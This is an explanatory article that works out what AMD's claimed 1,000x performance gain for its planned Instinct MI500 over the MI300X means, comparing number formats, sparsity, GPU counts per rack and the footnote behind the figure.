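# AMD's Instinct MI500 preview and its 1,000x performance claim

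## What must a reader know about AI chips, servers and racks?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors. It sells data-center GPUs under the name Instinct. These chips do many calculations in parallel, and companies use them to train and run AI models. Recent Instinct GPUs include the MI300X (2023), the MI355X (2025) and the MI455X (2026), and AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027. Each generation uses a new version of CDNA, AMD's family of designs for data-center GPUs. Customers rarely use one of these chips alone. AMD sold the MI300X in servers of eight and designed the MI455X for a cabinet that holds 72.

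### Operations per second

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. To produce the next token (a word or part of a word), a GPU multiplies numbers representing the text so far by the parameters, adds up the products, and repeats this through dozens of layers. In its white paper on the CDNA 5 design, AMD says that producing one token takes trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of memory requests in models with trillions of parameters. Most of these computations don't depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small multiplying circuits can do many of them at once.

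Because the work is so uniform, manufacturers quote a GPU's speed in arithmetic operations per second. Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is 10^18.

The number on a data sheet is usually the peak theoretical performance: the most operations per second the hardware could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Anyone can work it out from three design constants. The MI300X has 304 compute units, the blocks that contain its arithmetic circuits. According to AMD's white paper on CDNA 3, each unit can do 2,048 operations on 16-bit numbers per tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks up to 2.1 billion times a second:

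304 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion ≈ 1.31 × 10^15

That makes 1.31 petaflops, and no program had to run to establish it.

Real programs fall short of the peak, often by a lot, and memory is a large part of the reason. A GPU keeps the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. The MI300X can fetch 5.3 trillion bytes per second from HBM. Its peak with 8-bit numbers is 2.61 petaflops, so it must perform about 490 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. When a model with 8-bit parameters writes a reply for a single user, each parameter arrives as one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition. By this rough count, the arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time. Operators close much of the gap by answering many users at once, so that each parameter is fetched once and used for all their replies.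 The problem remains, though, and AMD's blog post on CDNA 5 still gives token-by-token generation as an example of memory-bound work.

### FP16, FP8 and FP4

Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and ten for its digits. FP8 uses eight, and CDNA 3 supports two versions of it. The training version has more exponent bits, which give it a wider range, while the version for inference (running a finished model) has more digit bits, which give it finer steps. FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one digit bit, so it can represent only 15 different values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

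Numbers that coarse are of little use without microscaling, a correction AMD describes in its CDNA 4 white paper. A block of typically 32 numbers shares one scale factor, and the hardware multiplies the whole block by it. With a scale of 1/1,024, a stored 3 stands for about 0.003, while the next block can have a scale a thousand times larger. The shared factor takes eight bits, which adds only a quarter of a bit per number. AMD's specifications mark these formats with MX, as in MXFP4. How well a model answers at four bits depends on the model and on how its developers convert it, which peak performance figures don't measure.

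Using fewer bits per number raises the speed because the same data paths carry more numbers at a time, with what AMD calls a minor increase in power. It also saves memory: a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) in FP16, 1 TB in FP8 and a little over 0.5 TB in FP4, so the chip fetches correspondingly fewer bytes for each token.

The MI300X does not support FP4 in hardware. AMD's data sheet for the Instinct family lists the format as "N/A" for that chip, and *AMD Instinct MI355X*, a chip profile from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the MI355X as AMD's first GPU with FP4 throughput. Software can still store a model's parameters in four bits on an MI300X and expand them just before the arithmetic. This saves memory, but the multiplications then run at the speed of the larger format. Anyone comparing a newer chip's FP4 speed with the MI300X therefore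 has to use the older chip's FP8 or FP16 speed.

### Dense and sparse figures

Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zeros, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum. Since CDNA 3, AMD's matrix circuits have been able to skip these multiplications when at least two of every four values are zero. The chip keeps the remaining values and a record of their positions. This doubles theoretical throughput, but a model can benefit only if its zeros fall in the required pattern. A sparse performance figure includes the skipped operations, while a dense figure counts only those the chip carries out.

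AMD's data sheet for the MI300X shows how much a chip's stated speed depends on number format and sparsity. The chip reaches 1.31 petaflops dense and 2.61 sparse in FP16, and 2.61 dense and 5.23 sparse in FP8. The highest figure is four times the lowest, and "2.61 petaflops" could mean either sparse FP16 or dense FP8. Marketing tends to use the higher figures. AMD introduced the eight-GPU MI300X server with a headline figure of 42 petaflops, which is for FP8 with sparsity, while the dense figure is 20.9.

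AMD has since quoted fewer sparse figures. Its CDNA 4 white paper listed 20 petaflops of sparse FP4 for the MI355X, but the chip's current product page lists only the dense figure of 10.1 petaflops. For the MI455X, AMD quotes a sparse speed for FP16 but not for FP8 or FP4.

### Three generations compared

The table gives AMD's own specifications. All speeds are dense peaks for one GPU, in petaflops. FP32 and FP6 are the 32-bit and 6-bit formats in the same family.

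| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Design | CDNA 3 | CDNA 4 | CDNA 5 |
| Memory | 192 GB HBM3 | 288 GB HBM3E | 432 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| FP32 (matrix) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| FP16 | 1.31 | 2.52 | 5.03 |
| FP8 | 2.61 | 5.03 | 20.13 |
| FP6 | not supported | 10.07 | 20.13 |
| FP4 | not supported | 10.07 | 40.26 |

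From the MI355X to the MI455X, speed quadrupled in FP8 and FP4 but only doubled in FP16. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, a trade publication's technical account, attributes the quadrupling to more work per clock tick, since both chips have 256 active compute blocks and the same maximum clock speed. Each MI455X block does 65,536 FP4 operations per tick, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), so 256 blocks running at 2.4 billion ticks a second reach about 40 petaflops.

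AMD achieved some of this by giving up speed in 64-bit matrix arithmetic, which scientific simulations rely on. The peak fell from 163 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) on the MI300X to 5 on the MI455X, and AMD plans a separate chip, the MI430X, for that market. Between the same two chips, FP8 speed grew 7.7-fold but memory bandwidth grew only 4.4-fold, so the speedup is less than 7.7-fold for a job that mostly waits for memory.

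### From the eight-GPU platform to the rack

A trillion parameters in FP4 don't fit in even the MI455X's 432 GB of memory, so operators of the largest models have to spread them over several GPUs. For the MI300X, AMD's unit for this was the "platform", which put eight GPUs on one circuit board inside a server and linked each GPU directly to the other seven. The eight GPUs together have 1.5 TB of memory.

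Eight GPUs with such links form a scale-up domain, a set that can work almost as one machine. Each GPU can read and write the others' memory directly. Software has to send messages to GPUs in other servers over a much slower network, which engineers call scale-out. An MI355X, for example, can exchange 1.07 TB/s with the other GPUs in its server, but its connection to the outside network carries about a tenth of that.

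The border matters because the GPUs that share a model have to exchange data constantly. In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes its share, and then all the GPUs combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. A model with a hundred layers needs at least a hundred of these exchanges for every token, and the arithmetic units may stand idle during each one. Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. Their parameters are divided among many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If the experts are on different GPUs, each token's data has to travel to the right GPUs and back.

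Long texts also strain the eight-GPU server's memory. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written so far (the KV cache), which grows in proportion to the length of the text. The CDNA 4 white paper contrasts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which accepted 2,048 tokens, with later models that accept up to 2 million. A model with a trillion parameters in FP8 leaves about 0.5 TB of memory free on an MI300X platform, and the caches of all current users must fit in that space.

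AMD responded by extending the scale-up domain from the server to the whole rack. Its older racks hold up to 128 MI355X GPUs, but no more than eight share a domain because the rack consists of sixteen separate eight-GPU servers on a network. Without sparsity, the 128-GPU rack reaches 1.29 exaflops of FP4, compared with 2.9 exaflops for AMD's newer 72-GPU rack. AMD advertised the older rack at 2.57 exaflops, a figure that includes sparsity.

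A larger domain helps some models more than others. AMD claims significantly higher inference throughput specifically for models that do not fit on eight GPUs, and smaller models have less to gain. Any comparison between a rack and a platform also reflects the number of GPUs in each. A 72-GPU rack has nine times as many GPUs as an eight-GPU platform, so the rack's total would be nine times higher even with identical chips.

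### Helios

Helios is AMD's first rack with a single scale-up domain. It holds 72 MI455X GPUs in 18 trays, each with four GPUs and one conventional processor (CPU). Six more trays contain 12 network switches. Every GPU connects to every switch, so data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs, and each GPU can exchange up to 3.6 TB/s with the rest. Together the 72 GPUs have a peak of 2.9 exaflops in FP4 and half that in FP8, with 31 TB of HBM and a combined memory bandwidth of 1.7 petabytes per second. Nine months before the launch, AMD (2025) had announced the same arithmetic speed but a memory bandwidth of 1.4 petabytes per second.

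The cabinet is 1.2 meters wide and needs liquid cooling. It draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, according to StorageReview, while the eight GPUs of an MI300X platform draw at most 6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server. In November, Peddie (2026) reported in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD had added a second GPU option for Helios, the MI450X, which is a version of the MI455X with less memory.

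## What did AMD say at CES 2026, and how did it define the 1,000x?

Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, gave the opening keynote at CES, an annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, on 5 January 2026. At the event, AMD gave an early look at the Helios rack and introduced the MI440X, a GPU for companies that want to run AI on eight-GPU servers in their own buildings. It only previewed the MI500, which got three sentences in the press release (AMD, 2026). AMD planned to launch the series in 2027 and said it was "on track" for "up to a 1,000x increase in AI performance" over the MI300X. The series would combine the CDNA 6 design with a 2-nanometer manufacturing process and HBM4E memory. The release gives no speed, memory capacity or power figure for the MI500, so the 1,000x multiple was the only performance number AMD offered.

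Su made the same claim on stage. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X* quotes her as calling the MI500 "another major leap" after the MI400 generation, which includes the MI455X. She said that with its launch in 2027, AMD was on track for a "1000 times increase in AI performance over the last four years".

### The yottaflops forecast

AMD presented its new hardware as an answer to a forecast of global computing capacity. A zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second and a yottaflop is 10^24. AMD put global capacity at about 100 zettaflops in January 2026 and projected more than 10 yottaflops within five years, a hundredfold increase. Zuhair's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says the World Will Need “YottaScale” Compute Power* reproduced a keynote slide that described the projected total as a 10,000-fold increase over 2022, which puts the 2022 total at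 about one zettaflop. On these figures growth is slowing, since the first hundredfold increase took less than four years and AMD allows five for the next. Su still told the audience that there had "never, ever been anything like this in the history of computing", as the electronics trade magazine AEI reported.

If AMD's forecast of 10 yottaflops is counted in FP4, it equals about 3.4 million Helios racks, with some 250 million GPUs and a power draw of roughly 800 gigawatts. The release doesn't give a number format for the forecast, and in FP16 the count would be eight times higher. Nobody could plausibly build that in five years, so the forecast is in effect an argument for much faster hardware. AMD's blog post *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* argued that system architecture and software become as important as silicon at this scale, and it presented Helios as a critical part of the company's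 plan.

The forecast and the 1,000x claim use similar round multiples and appeared in the same keynote, but neither follows from the other. The forecast totals the computing capacity of every machine in the world, which can rise because customers buy more machines or because each machine gets faster. The MI500 claim compares two products.

### Three wordings of one claim

AMD described the comparison in three ways on the same day.

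| Where | Newer side | Older side | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the press release | "MI500 Series" | "MI300X GPUs introduced in 2023" | "AI performance" |
| Su's keynote | AMD's position at the MI500 launch in 2027 | Four years earlier, with no product named in that sentence | "AI performance" |
| Footnote 1 to the release | An "AI Rack" with MI500 GPUs | An "MI300X platform" | "Peak theoretical precision performance" |

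Most people who read only the body of the release would conclude that one new GPU does the work of a thousand old ones. The wording allows other readings, since "MI500 Series" could include a rack built from the chips, and the plural "GPUs" could mean several MI300X chips together. But AMD doesn't hint at either in that sentence, and it names GPUs as the older hardware being compared.

Su's version of the claim, a factor of 1,000 over four years, works out to about 5.6 times a year. The footnote shows that the size of the machine also changed between the start and end of the period, so this rate doesn't measure improvement in AMD's chips alone.

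AMD explains how it arrived at the figure in only one of the three passages, the two-sentence footnote below the legal notice at the end of the release.

### The footnote, phrase by phrase

AMD begins by attributing the figure to "engineering projections by AMD Performance Labs in December 2025". The lab is part of AMD, so this is the company's estimate of its own product. AMD did not claim to have measured an MI500's performance. It made the estimate about a month before the keynote and at least a year before the planned launch.

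A projection of this kind can still be careful. In December 2025 AMD's engineers would have had targets for the few design constants that determine the MI500's peak speed. Almost all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from those targets, which could still change, because the MI300X has been on sale since 2023 and its constants are fixed.

The quantity AMD projected is "peak theoretical precision performance". "Precision" presumably refers to the number format, but AMD doesn't name one.

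This phrase narrows "AI performance" to a peak figure, which doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the links between GPUs, or the quality of the software. AMD did not project how many tokens per second an MI500 rack would produce or how quickly it would train a model. Software alone can make a large difference to real speed. In a post on the MI350 series, AMD reported that moving from version 6 to version 7 of ROCm, its software for running programs on Instinct GPUs, made the MI300X 3.5 times as fast on average across a suite of inference tests and 3 times as fast in training. The chip's peak did not change. A comparison of measured speeds would therefore have to name the software version on each side.

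The footnote compares an "MI500 Series GPU powered AI Rack" with "an AMD Instinct MI300X platform". This comparison is the most important part of the footnote because a rack and a platform hold different numbers of GPUs.

AMD ends the footnote by warning that results are "subject to change when products are released in market". The legal notice above it classes statements about the performance, availability and timing of AMD products, including the MI500, as forward-looking under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a US law that limits investors' ability to sue over forecasts that come with such warnings. The risks AMD names include manufacturing yields and its own ability to introduce products on time with the expected performance. This is standard language for a listed company, so readers can infer little from it about AMD's confidence in the 1,000x figure. In July 2026,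 AMD changed the figure to "more than 2,000 times", using a different measure.

In the release's other footnote, AMD explains how it rates its laptop processors, in trillions of operations per second. It says the rating is a maximum for an optimal scenario, "may not be typical", and can vary with the system configuration, the AI model and the software version. All of these cautions apply at least as strongly to the MI500 figure, but AMD attached them only to the laptop chips.

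### What AMD left out

The largest omission is the number of GPUs in the MI500 rack, which is needed to convert the claim into a gain per GPU.

AMD also gave no number format for either side of the comparison. If it used FP4 for the new rack, it must have used a larger format for the MI300X, most likely FP8 or FP16. Eight MI300X GPUs have a dense peak of 10.5 petaflops in FP16 and 20.9 in FP8, so 1,000x implies about twice as much performance if the baseline is FP8.

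Sparsity can double the baseline again, to about 42 petaflops in FP8. AMD does not specify in the footnote whether it used dense or sparse figures, and its platform figures are sometimes published without that label. TechRadar's *AMD sheds more light on 128 GPU MI355X DLC rack* (2025), for example, gives 80.5 petaflops in FP8 for a platform of MI355X GPUs. The dense figure for eight of those chips is 40.3 petaflops, so the published number must include sparsity, but the passage doesn't mention it. Depending on the baseline AMD chose, the rack speed implied by the 1,000x claim could vary fourfold.

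AMD also left out power and price. A Helios rack draws roughly 40 times as much power as the eight GPUs of an MI300X platform, although the platform figure excludes the rest of the server. A data center with a fixed power supply could therefore run many of the older servers in place of one rack, so its owner would want to know the gain per kilowatt as well as per dollar. In the same release, AMD promotes a small desktop computer, the Ryzen AI Halo, for its "tokens-per-second-per-dollar", which combines actual output with cost, but it gave neither figure for the MI500.

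AMD had good commercial reasons to keep the MI500's size, power and price from its competitors more than a year before launch. But it could have named the number format and stated whether the figures were dense without revealing much about the hardware.

### How many GPUs are in a "platform"?

The number eight comes from AMD's usual terminology, not from the footnote. AMD kept that terminology for the generation after the MI300X, and TechRadar's report on the MI355X rack describes an MI350X platform "with 8 GPUs". In its technical post on CDNA 5, AMD also describes earlier AI systems as typically built from eight-GPU servers, and calls the move from those servers to a full rack perhaps the largest architectural shift in the new generation. The 1,000x figure compares a system from before that shift with one from after it.

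According to a January 2026 report in The Register, a technology news site, AMD later clarified that the 1,000x claim compares a server with eight MI300X GPUs to an MI500 rack with an unspecified number of GPUs.

So the claimed speedup from one MI300X to one MI500 is less than 1,000-fold if the MI500 rack holds more than eight GPUs. With 72 GPUs, as in Helios, it would be about 111-fold.

### How the press handled the claim

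Much of the coverage repeated the claim as a comparison between individual chips. Constellation Research's *AMD previews Instinct MI500 GPUs, physical AI, Helios integrated racks* says that MI500 GPUs "provide 1000x more AI performance" than MI300X GPUs. This wording omits both of AMD's qualifiers, "up to" and "on track", and describes a product planned for 2027 in the present tense. AEI also presented the figure as a comparison between GPUs.

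TechRadar's *AMD says its Instinct MI500 AI accelerator will come in 2027* (2026) was more careful, keeping both qualifiers and attributing the number to AMD. It noted that AMD had shared no detailed benchmarks because the product was still some way from release. It too gave the baseline simply as the MI300X.

Tom's Hardware also compared accelerator with accelerator, but added that AMD "does not exactly define comparison metrics". AMD did not specify number formats or GPU counts, but its footnote did define the comparison as a projected peak for a rack against a platform. Without a definition to work from, Tom's Hardware tried to explain the gain by changes in technology: three generations of chip design and memory, added support for FP4 and other low-precision formats, faster links between GPUs, and possibly a faster connection to the server's main processor. These are real differences,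 but the list leaves out the number of GPUs on each side.

Several readers got closer in the comments below that article. One guessed that AMD was comparing FP4 speed with the MI300X's FP16 speed. Another thought the claim was "probably for whole system performance, not just a single card". A third found 1,000x for the chip "quite a stretch" but could believe 100x, which is near the per-GPU figure for a 72-GPU rack. That commenter also objected that gains in memory, arithmetic and connections don't multiply, because the slowest part of a system limits the whole. The objection is sound if the 1,000x is read as a gain in real speed, but it doesn't apply to the claim as AMD defined it, because a theoretical peak assumes no such limit.

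In the *CDNA 6 / Instinct MI500 series thread* (2026) on AnandTech's hobbyist forums, one user pasted the footnote in full and said they had no idea how to interpret it. They asked whether AMD was comparing a rack with a single platform of eight MI300X GPUs, and whether that left a gain of only about ten times over the MI400 generation. Another user called it "rather simple" and said AMD was comparing eight MI300X GPUs with a full MI500 rack. This user reached 1,000x by assuming FP16 for the old chips, FP4 for the new ones, and a rack with twice as many GPUs as Helios, each 1.75 times as fast. Those inputs were guesses, but the user's account of which machines were compared matches the clarification that The Register obtained from AMD.

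## What is known about the MI500 hardware?

AMD has published few specifications for the MI500. By July 2026 it had named the chip design, manufacturing process and memory type, the other main parts of the rack, and the kinds of links it would use. Its July announcements gave no memory size, power draw or GPU count, and the best-known GPU count, 256, comes from a leak.

| Date | Detail | Origin |
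|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A system of 256 MI500 GPUs, "UAL256" | SemiAnalysis, unconfirmed |
| Later in 2025 | 64 CPUs and three linked racks for that system | SemiAnalysis, unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | "Verano" CPUs and "Vulcano" networking for the 2027 rack | AMD |
| January 2026 | CDNA 6, a 2nm process, HBM4E memory | AMD |
| July 2026 | Copper and optical links, a "leadership" scale-up domain, and the Helios 500 rack with "Verano" CPUs and "Como" and "Monza" networking | AMD |

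### CDNA 6

Little is publicly known about CDNA 6 beyond its name. In roadmap slides of 23 July 2026, AMD (2026) listed new block-scaled number formats for the MI350 series and more formats at higher throughput for the MI400 series. The three entries for the MI500 cover memory, links and the scale-up domain, but not the arithmetic circuits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CDNA 6 will do more FP4 operations per clock cycle than CDNA 5 or add new formats.

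### A second generation at 2 nanometers

"2nm" is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the transistor measures two nanometers. Chips made with a newer generation normally fit more transistors into the same area and use less power per operation.

AMD's last two generations benefited from such a step. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) report in the SemiAnalysis article *AMD Advancing AI* that the compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) moved from a 5nm-class process in the MI300X to a 3nm-class one in the MI355X. They estimate that this gave each die about 30% more transistors. The MI455X then moved to 2nm for its compute dies and kept 3nm for other parts, and AMD stays at 2nm with the MI500.

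AMD could use a refined version of the process, but refinements within a generation typically improve speed or power by only several percent. Better manufacturing yields could also help a little. Chen and colleagues report that AMD switches on 32 of the 36 compute units on each MI355X die. Spare units let a manufacturer sell dies with small defects, and a mature process produces fewer defects. Switching on all 36 units of a similar die would give AMD only 12.5% more compute units.

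A new circuit design can add much more. Between the MI355X and the MI455X, FP4 operations per clock cycle quadrupled while the number of transistors rose by 73%, from 185 billion to 320 billion. Nvidia, AMD's main competitor, made room for 1.4 times as many FP4 circuits in its B300 GPU by removing most of the circuits for 8-bit integer and 64-bit matrix arithmetic, according to Chen and colleagues. AMD has less to gain from cutting 64-bit arithmetic because it already cut it in the MI455X.

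The remaining option is to put more silicon in each GPU. Chips and Cheese reported at the MI455X's launch that it uses CoWoS-L, a technique for mounting several dies and memory stacks side by side in one package. A larger package could hold more compute dies without a new manufacturing process, though it would cost more and draw more power.

Power is the harder limit. The MI355X draws 1,400 watts and the MI350X draws 1,000, yet Chen and colleagues found the MI355X less than 10% faster by its specifications. They expected a wider gap in real work, where power limits often stop AMD's and Nvidia's chips from holding their maximum clock speed. If AMD adds many more circuits without a large gain in efficiency, the MI500 will reach this limit sooner.

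A peak theoretical figure doesn't account for that. In AMD's July slides, the "measured" FP4 speed of an MI455X is 20 petaflops, half the chip's peak of 40. AMD doesn't explain the difference, which may be partly due to early software.

### Who will manufacture it?

In its January release, AMD (2026) promised "advanced 2nm process technology" without naming a manufacturer. Some news outlets added the name of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TweakTown's *AMD confirms next-gen Instinct MI500 AI accelerator uses CDNA 6, TSMC 2nm*, for example, presents TSMC's role as confirmed by AMD.

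This is a good guess. *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that TSMC owns the packaging technique used for the MI455X and makes the 2nm compute dies of AMD's current "Venice" server processors. Still, the January release doesn't support the word "confirms".

### HBM4E memory

HBM4E is a faster and larger version of HBM4, the memory in the MI455X. A stack of high-bandwidth memory has a fixed number of data pins, and its bandwidth is that number times the speed of each pin. The per-stack and per-pin figures in the table are calculated from AMD's published totals and rounded.

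| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| Stacks per GPU | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Capacity per stack | 24 GB | 36 GB | 36 GB |
| Data pins per stack | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Speed per pin (gigabits per second) | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Bandwidth per stack | 0.66 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 1.9 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth rose 2.9-fold from the MI355X to the MI455X because AMD used 50% more stacks and HBM4 has twice as many pins per stack. The pins are slightly slower, and capacity per stack did not change.

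HBM4E keeps the pin count of HBM4, so each stack has to gain bandwidth from faster pins. It gains capacity from denser memory chips or taller stacks. The similar step from HBM3 to HBM3E gave AMD about 50% more capacity and bandwidth with the same number of stacks. As an illustration, a similar gain over the MI455X would give the MI500 about 650 GB of memory and 35 TB/s of bandwidth. AMD has published neither number and could also change the number of stacks.

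A gain of that size would be much smaller than the fourfold increase in peak FP4 speed from the MI355X to the MI455X. If AMD quadruples arithmetic speed again, the MI500's arithmetic units will spend more of their time waiting for data in memory-bound work.

Supply of HBM4E memory was at an early stage in mid-2026. Günsch reported in *AMD Instinct und Helios*, a 23 July article for the German technology site ComputerBase, that Samsung and SK Hynix had been shipping samples for only a few weeks. SK Hynix started three weeks after Samsung. Chip designers use samples to check that the memory works with their processors before volume production, which AMD needs in time for a launch in 2027.

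In January, AMD's list of business risks included the availability of "essential equipment, materials, substrates or manufacturing processes". In its July release, *AAI 2026* (2026), the same item also includes "components (such as memory supply)". The addition shows that AMD had come to see memory as a risk worth naming, but the warning covers all of AMD's products, so it isn't evidence of a problem with HBM4E in particular.

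### The Helios 500 rack

AMD will sell the MI500 in a rack named Helios 500. It announced the name in July 2026, together with the processors and networking chips that accompany the GPUs.

The CPU is "Verano", which Günsch describes as the low-power branch of the Epyc 9006 family, with the same Zen 6 generation of cores as the "Venice" CPUs in today's Helios. Customers will therefore get a new GPU generation with a variant of the current CPU generation. AMD groups Verano with the CPUs for "host nodes", which prepare work for the GPUs and supply them with data.

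AMD (2025) said in November that the 2027 rack would use "Vulcano", the network chip that Helios already uses to reach other racks at 800 gigabits per second. By July 2026, AMD had replaced it with two new chips, "Como" and "Monza". The current Helios also uses two chips, Vulcano for traffic between racks and "Salina" for storage, security and the connection to the rest of the data center. Como and Monza presumably divide the work in a similar way, but AMD hasn't published their roles or speeds.

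This change could matter to customers who train a model across many racks. It does not affect the 1,000x figure, which is a theoretical peak.

### Copper and optical links

In July, AMD also promised "Copper And Optical Interconnect" and a "Leadership GPU Scale Up Domain" for the MI500. AMD uses "leadership" throughout its marketing for products it considers ahead of the competition, so the word suggests a domain larger than Helios's 72 GPUs, but AMD gave no number.

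A larger domain would help AMD compete for the largest models. An MI355X reaches GPUs in other servers at 50 gigabytes per second, while GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack from the same period, communicate with each other at 900 gigabytes per second. Chen and colleagues concluded that AMD's chip would be 18 times slower at mixture-of-experts exchanges across servers.

Copper makes it hard to extend a domain beyond one cabinet. Electrical signals weaken with distance, and they weaken faster at higher signaling speeds. At around 200 gigabits per second per lane, roughly the rate of the links in Helios, a plain copper cable works over only a meter or two. Helios stays within that range because its GPUs and switches share a cabinet.

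Connecting the GPUs also takes many cables. Each Helios GPU has 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth, or 1.8 TB/s in each direction. That requires 72 lanes at 200 gigabits per second for each GPU, or about 5,200 lanes for the rack. A domain of 256 GPUs with the same bandwidth per GPU would need more than 18,000 lanes, many of them between cabinets.

Optical links avoid copper's distance limit. A laser and a modulator turn the electrical signal into light, a glass fiber carries it tens of meters with almost no loss, and a detector at the other end converts it back into an electrical signal. The conversion uses power and adds cost, and lasers are one more component that can fail, so designers prefer copper wherever it reaches. Using copper for short distances and fiber for long ones would fit AMD's wording, but AMD hasn't described the arrangement.

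AMD also hasn't said which connections will be optical. Data centers already use fiber for the slower network between racks, so the new optical connections are probably the scale-up links. Günsch understood the announcement to mean that the Instinct line will use optical connections for the first time. It is unclear whether AMD will build the optics into the GPU's package or use separate modules at the edge of each tray. Optics in the package save power because the electrical signal travels only a few millimeters or centimeters before it becomes light, but they are harder to repair.

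### The 256-GPU leak

The most specific description of an MI500 system predates AMD's optical announcement by more than a year. On 13 June 2025, Chen and colleagues wrote that AMD would release a 256-GPU system called the "MI500 UAL256" in late 2027. They count whole GPUs, while the 576 in Nvidia's NVL576, which they mention for comparison, is the number of compute dies, with four in each of its 144 GPUs.

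Later in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* relayed further details from SemiAnalysis. The system would consist of three linked racks. Each outer rack would hold 32 trays, with one Verano CPU and four GPUs per tray, for a total of 64 CPUs and 256 GPUs. The middle rack would hold 18 trays of switches, and the whole system would be liquid-cooled. Tom's Hardware called the plans early and the name tentative. Both articles rely on SemiAnalysis, so they count as one source.

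In this layout, every link between a GPU and a switch runs from one cabinet to another, whereas in Helios these links all stay inside a single cabinet. Placing the switches in the middle keeps the cables as short as possible, which would suit a design that still relied on copper. Optical links would give AMD more freedom in where to place the switches. AMD may also have changed the layout since.

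The leaked numbers are consistent with each other if the new system has as many switches per tray as Helios and each switch has the same capacity, which the leak doesn't establish. Helios has two switches per tray, and Chen and colleagues expected AMD to use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which handles 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second. Eighteen trays with two switches of that capacity would provide 36 × 512 = 18,432 lanes, exactly the number that 256 GPUs need at 72 lanes each. The leaked system could therefore connect every GPU to every switch, as Helios does, without increasing the link speed per GPU.

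The switches might also be of a different type. "UAL" stands for UALink, an open standard for connecting GPUs. Helios sends UALink traffic over Ethernet, and Chen and colleagues explained in 2025 that dedicated UALink switches would not be ready by late 2026. Tom's Hardware described the MI500 system's switches as UALink switches, which would mean that AMD planned to drop Ethernet for these links. AMD's July 2026 roadmap lists UALink over Ethernet for the MI400 series but no protocol for the MI500.

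AMD's own statements are consistent with the leak but don't confirm it. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD had already said in 2025 that its 2027 system would have more compute trays than Helios. If each tray holds four GPUs, as in Helios, the system would have more than 72 GPUs. In November 2025, AMD wrote that scale-up networking "tightly couples hundreds of GPUs", which fits 256 better than 72, but it was describing the technology in general, not the MI500. The optical links announced in July 2026 would make it easier to build a domain that spans several cabinets.

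None of these statements contradicts the figure of 256 either. However, AMD calls Helios 500 a rack, and the footnote behind the 1,000x claim also refers to a single "AI Rack", while the leaked system fills three. An outer cabinet of that system has no switches for its 128 GPUs, so it couldn't work as a scale-up domain by itself. If AMD kept the leaked design, its "rack" would have to mean all three cabinets, which would have 32 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU server in the comparison.

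## What could add up to a factor of 1,000?

AMD's footnote on the MI500 doesn't include the number of GPUs in the rack or the number format, so outsiders can't reproduce the 1,000x figure. But they can reproduce a similar claim AMD made for Helios three months earlier.

### The 36x claim for Helios

In October 2025, AMD said that Helios would deliver "up to 36× higher performance compared to previous generations". The footnote to that claim also cites engineering projections of "peak theoretical precision performance", but it lists every input. It compares 72 MI450-series GPUs with a platform of eight MI355X GPUs, both using dense FP4. "MI450 series" was AMD's name at the time for the chips that became the MI455X.

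The MI455X has a dense FP4 peak of 40.3 petaflops and the MI355X has one of 10.1, which gives:

(72 × 40.3) / (8 × 10.1) ≈ 36

The rack has 9 times as many GPUs, and each GPU is 4 times as fast. AMD launched Helios with the peak speed it had projected (AMD, 2026).

Comparing in FP4 favors the new chip. In FP16, where the chip's peak speed only doubled, the same rack would be 18 times as fast as the same server. The FP4 comparison is fair for customers who run finished models at four bits, but the FP16 figure is the relevant one for those who train in FP16.

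The choice of older machine made a bigger difference. AMD compared Helios with a single server, although it also offered the MI355X in racks of 128. Helios is only about 2.2 times as fast as one of those racks in dense FP4. According to Chen and colleagues, AMD marketed the rack of separate servers as a "rack scale solution", a label they ridiculed.

For the same generation, AMD also claims a tenfold increase over the MI355X in its Helios brochure. *Ain’t Too Proud*, an xpu.pub article on the MI455X's design, reports gains of 4 to 34 times in running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a cost per token up to 18 times lower.

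| From the MI355X to the MI455X | Gain |
|---|---|
| Helios against an eight-GPU server, peak FP4 | 36x |
| Helios against an eight-GPU server, peak FP16 | 18x |
| Helios against a 128-GPU rack of servers, peak FP4 | 2.2x |
| One GPU against one GPU, peak FP4 | 4x |
| One GPU against one GPU, peak FP16 | 2x |
| AMD's Helios brochure | 10x |
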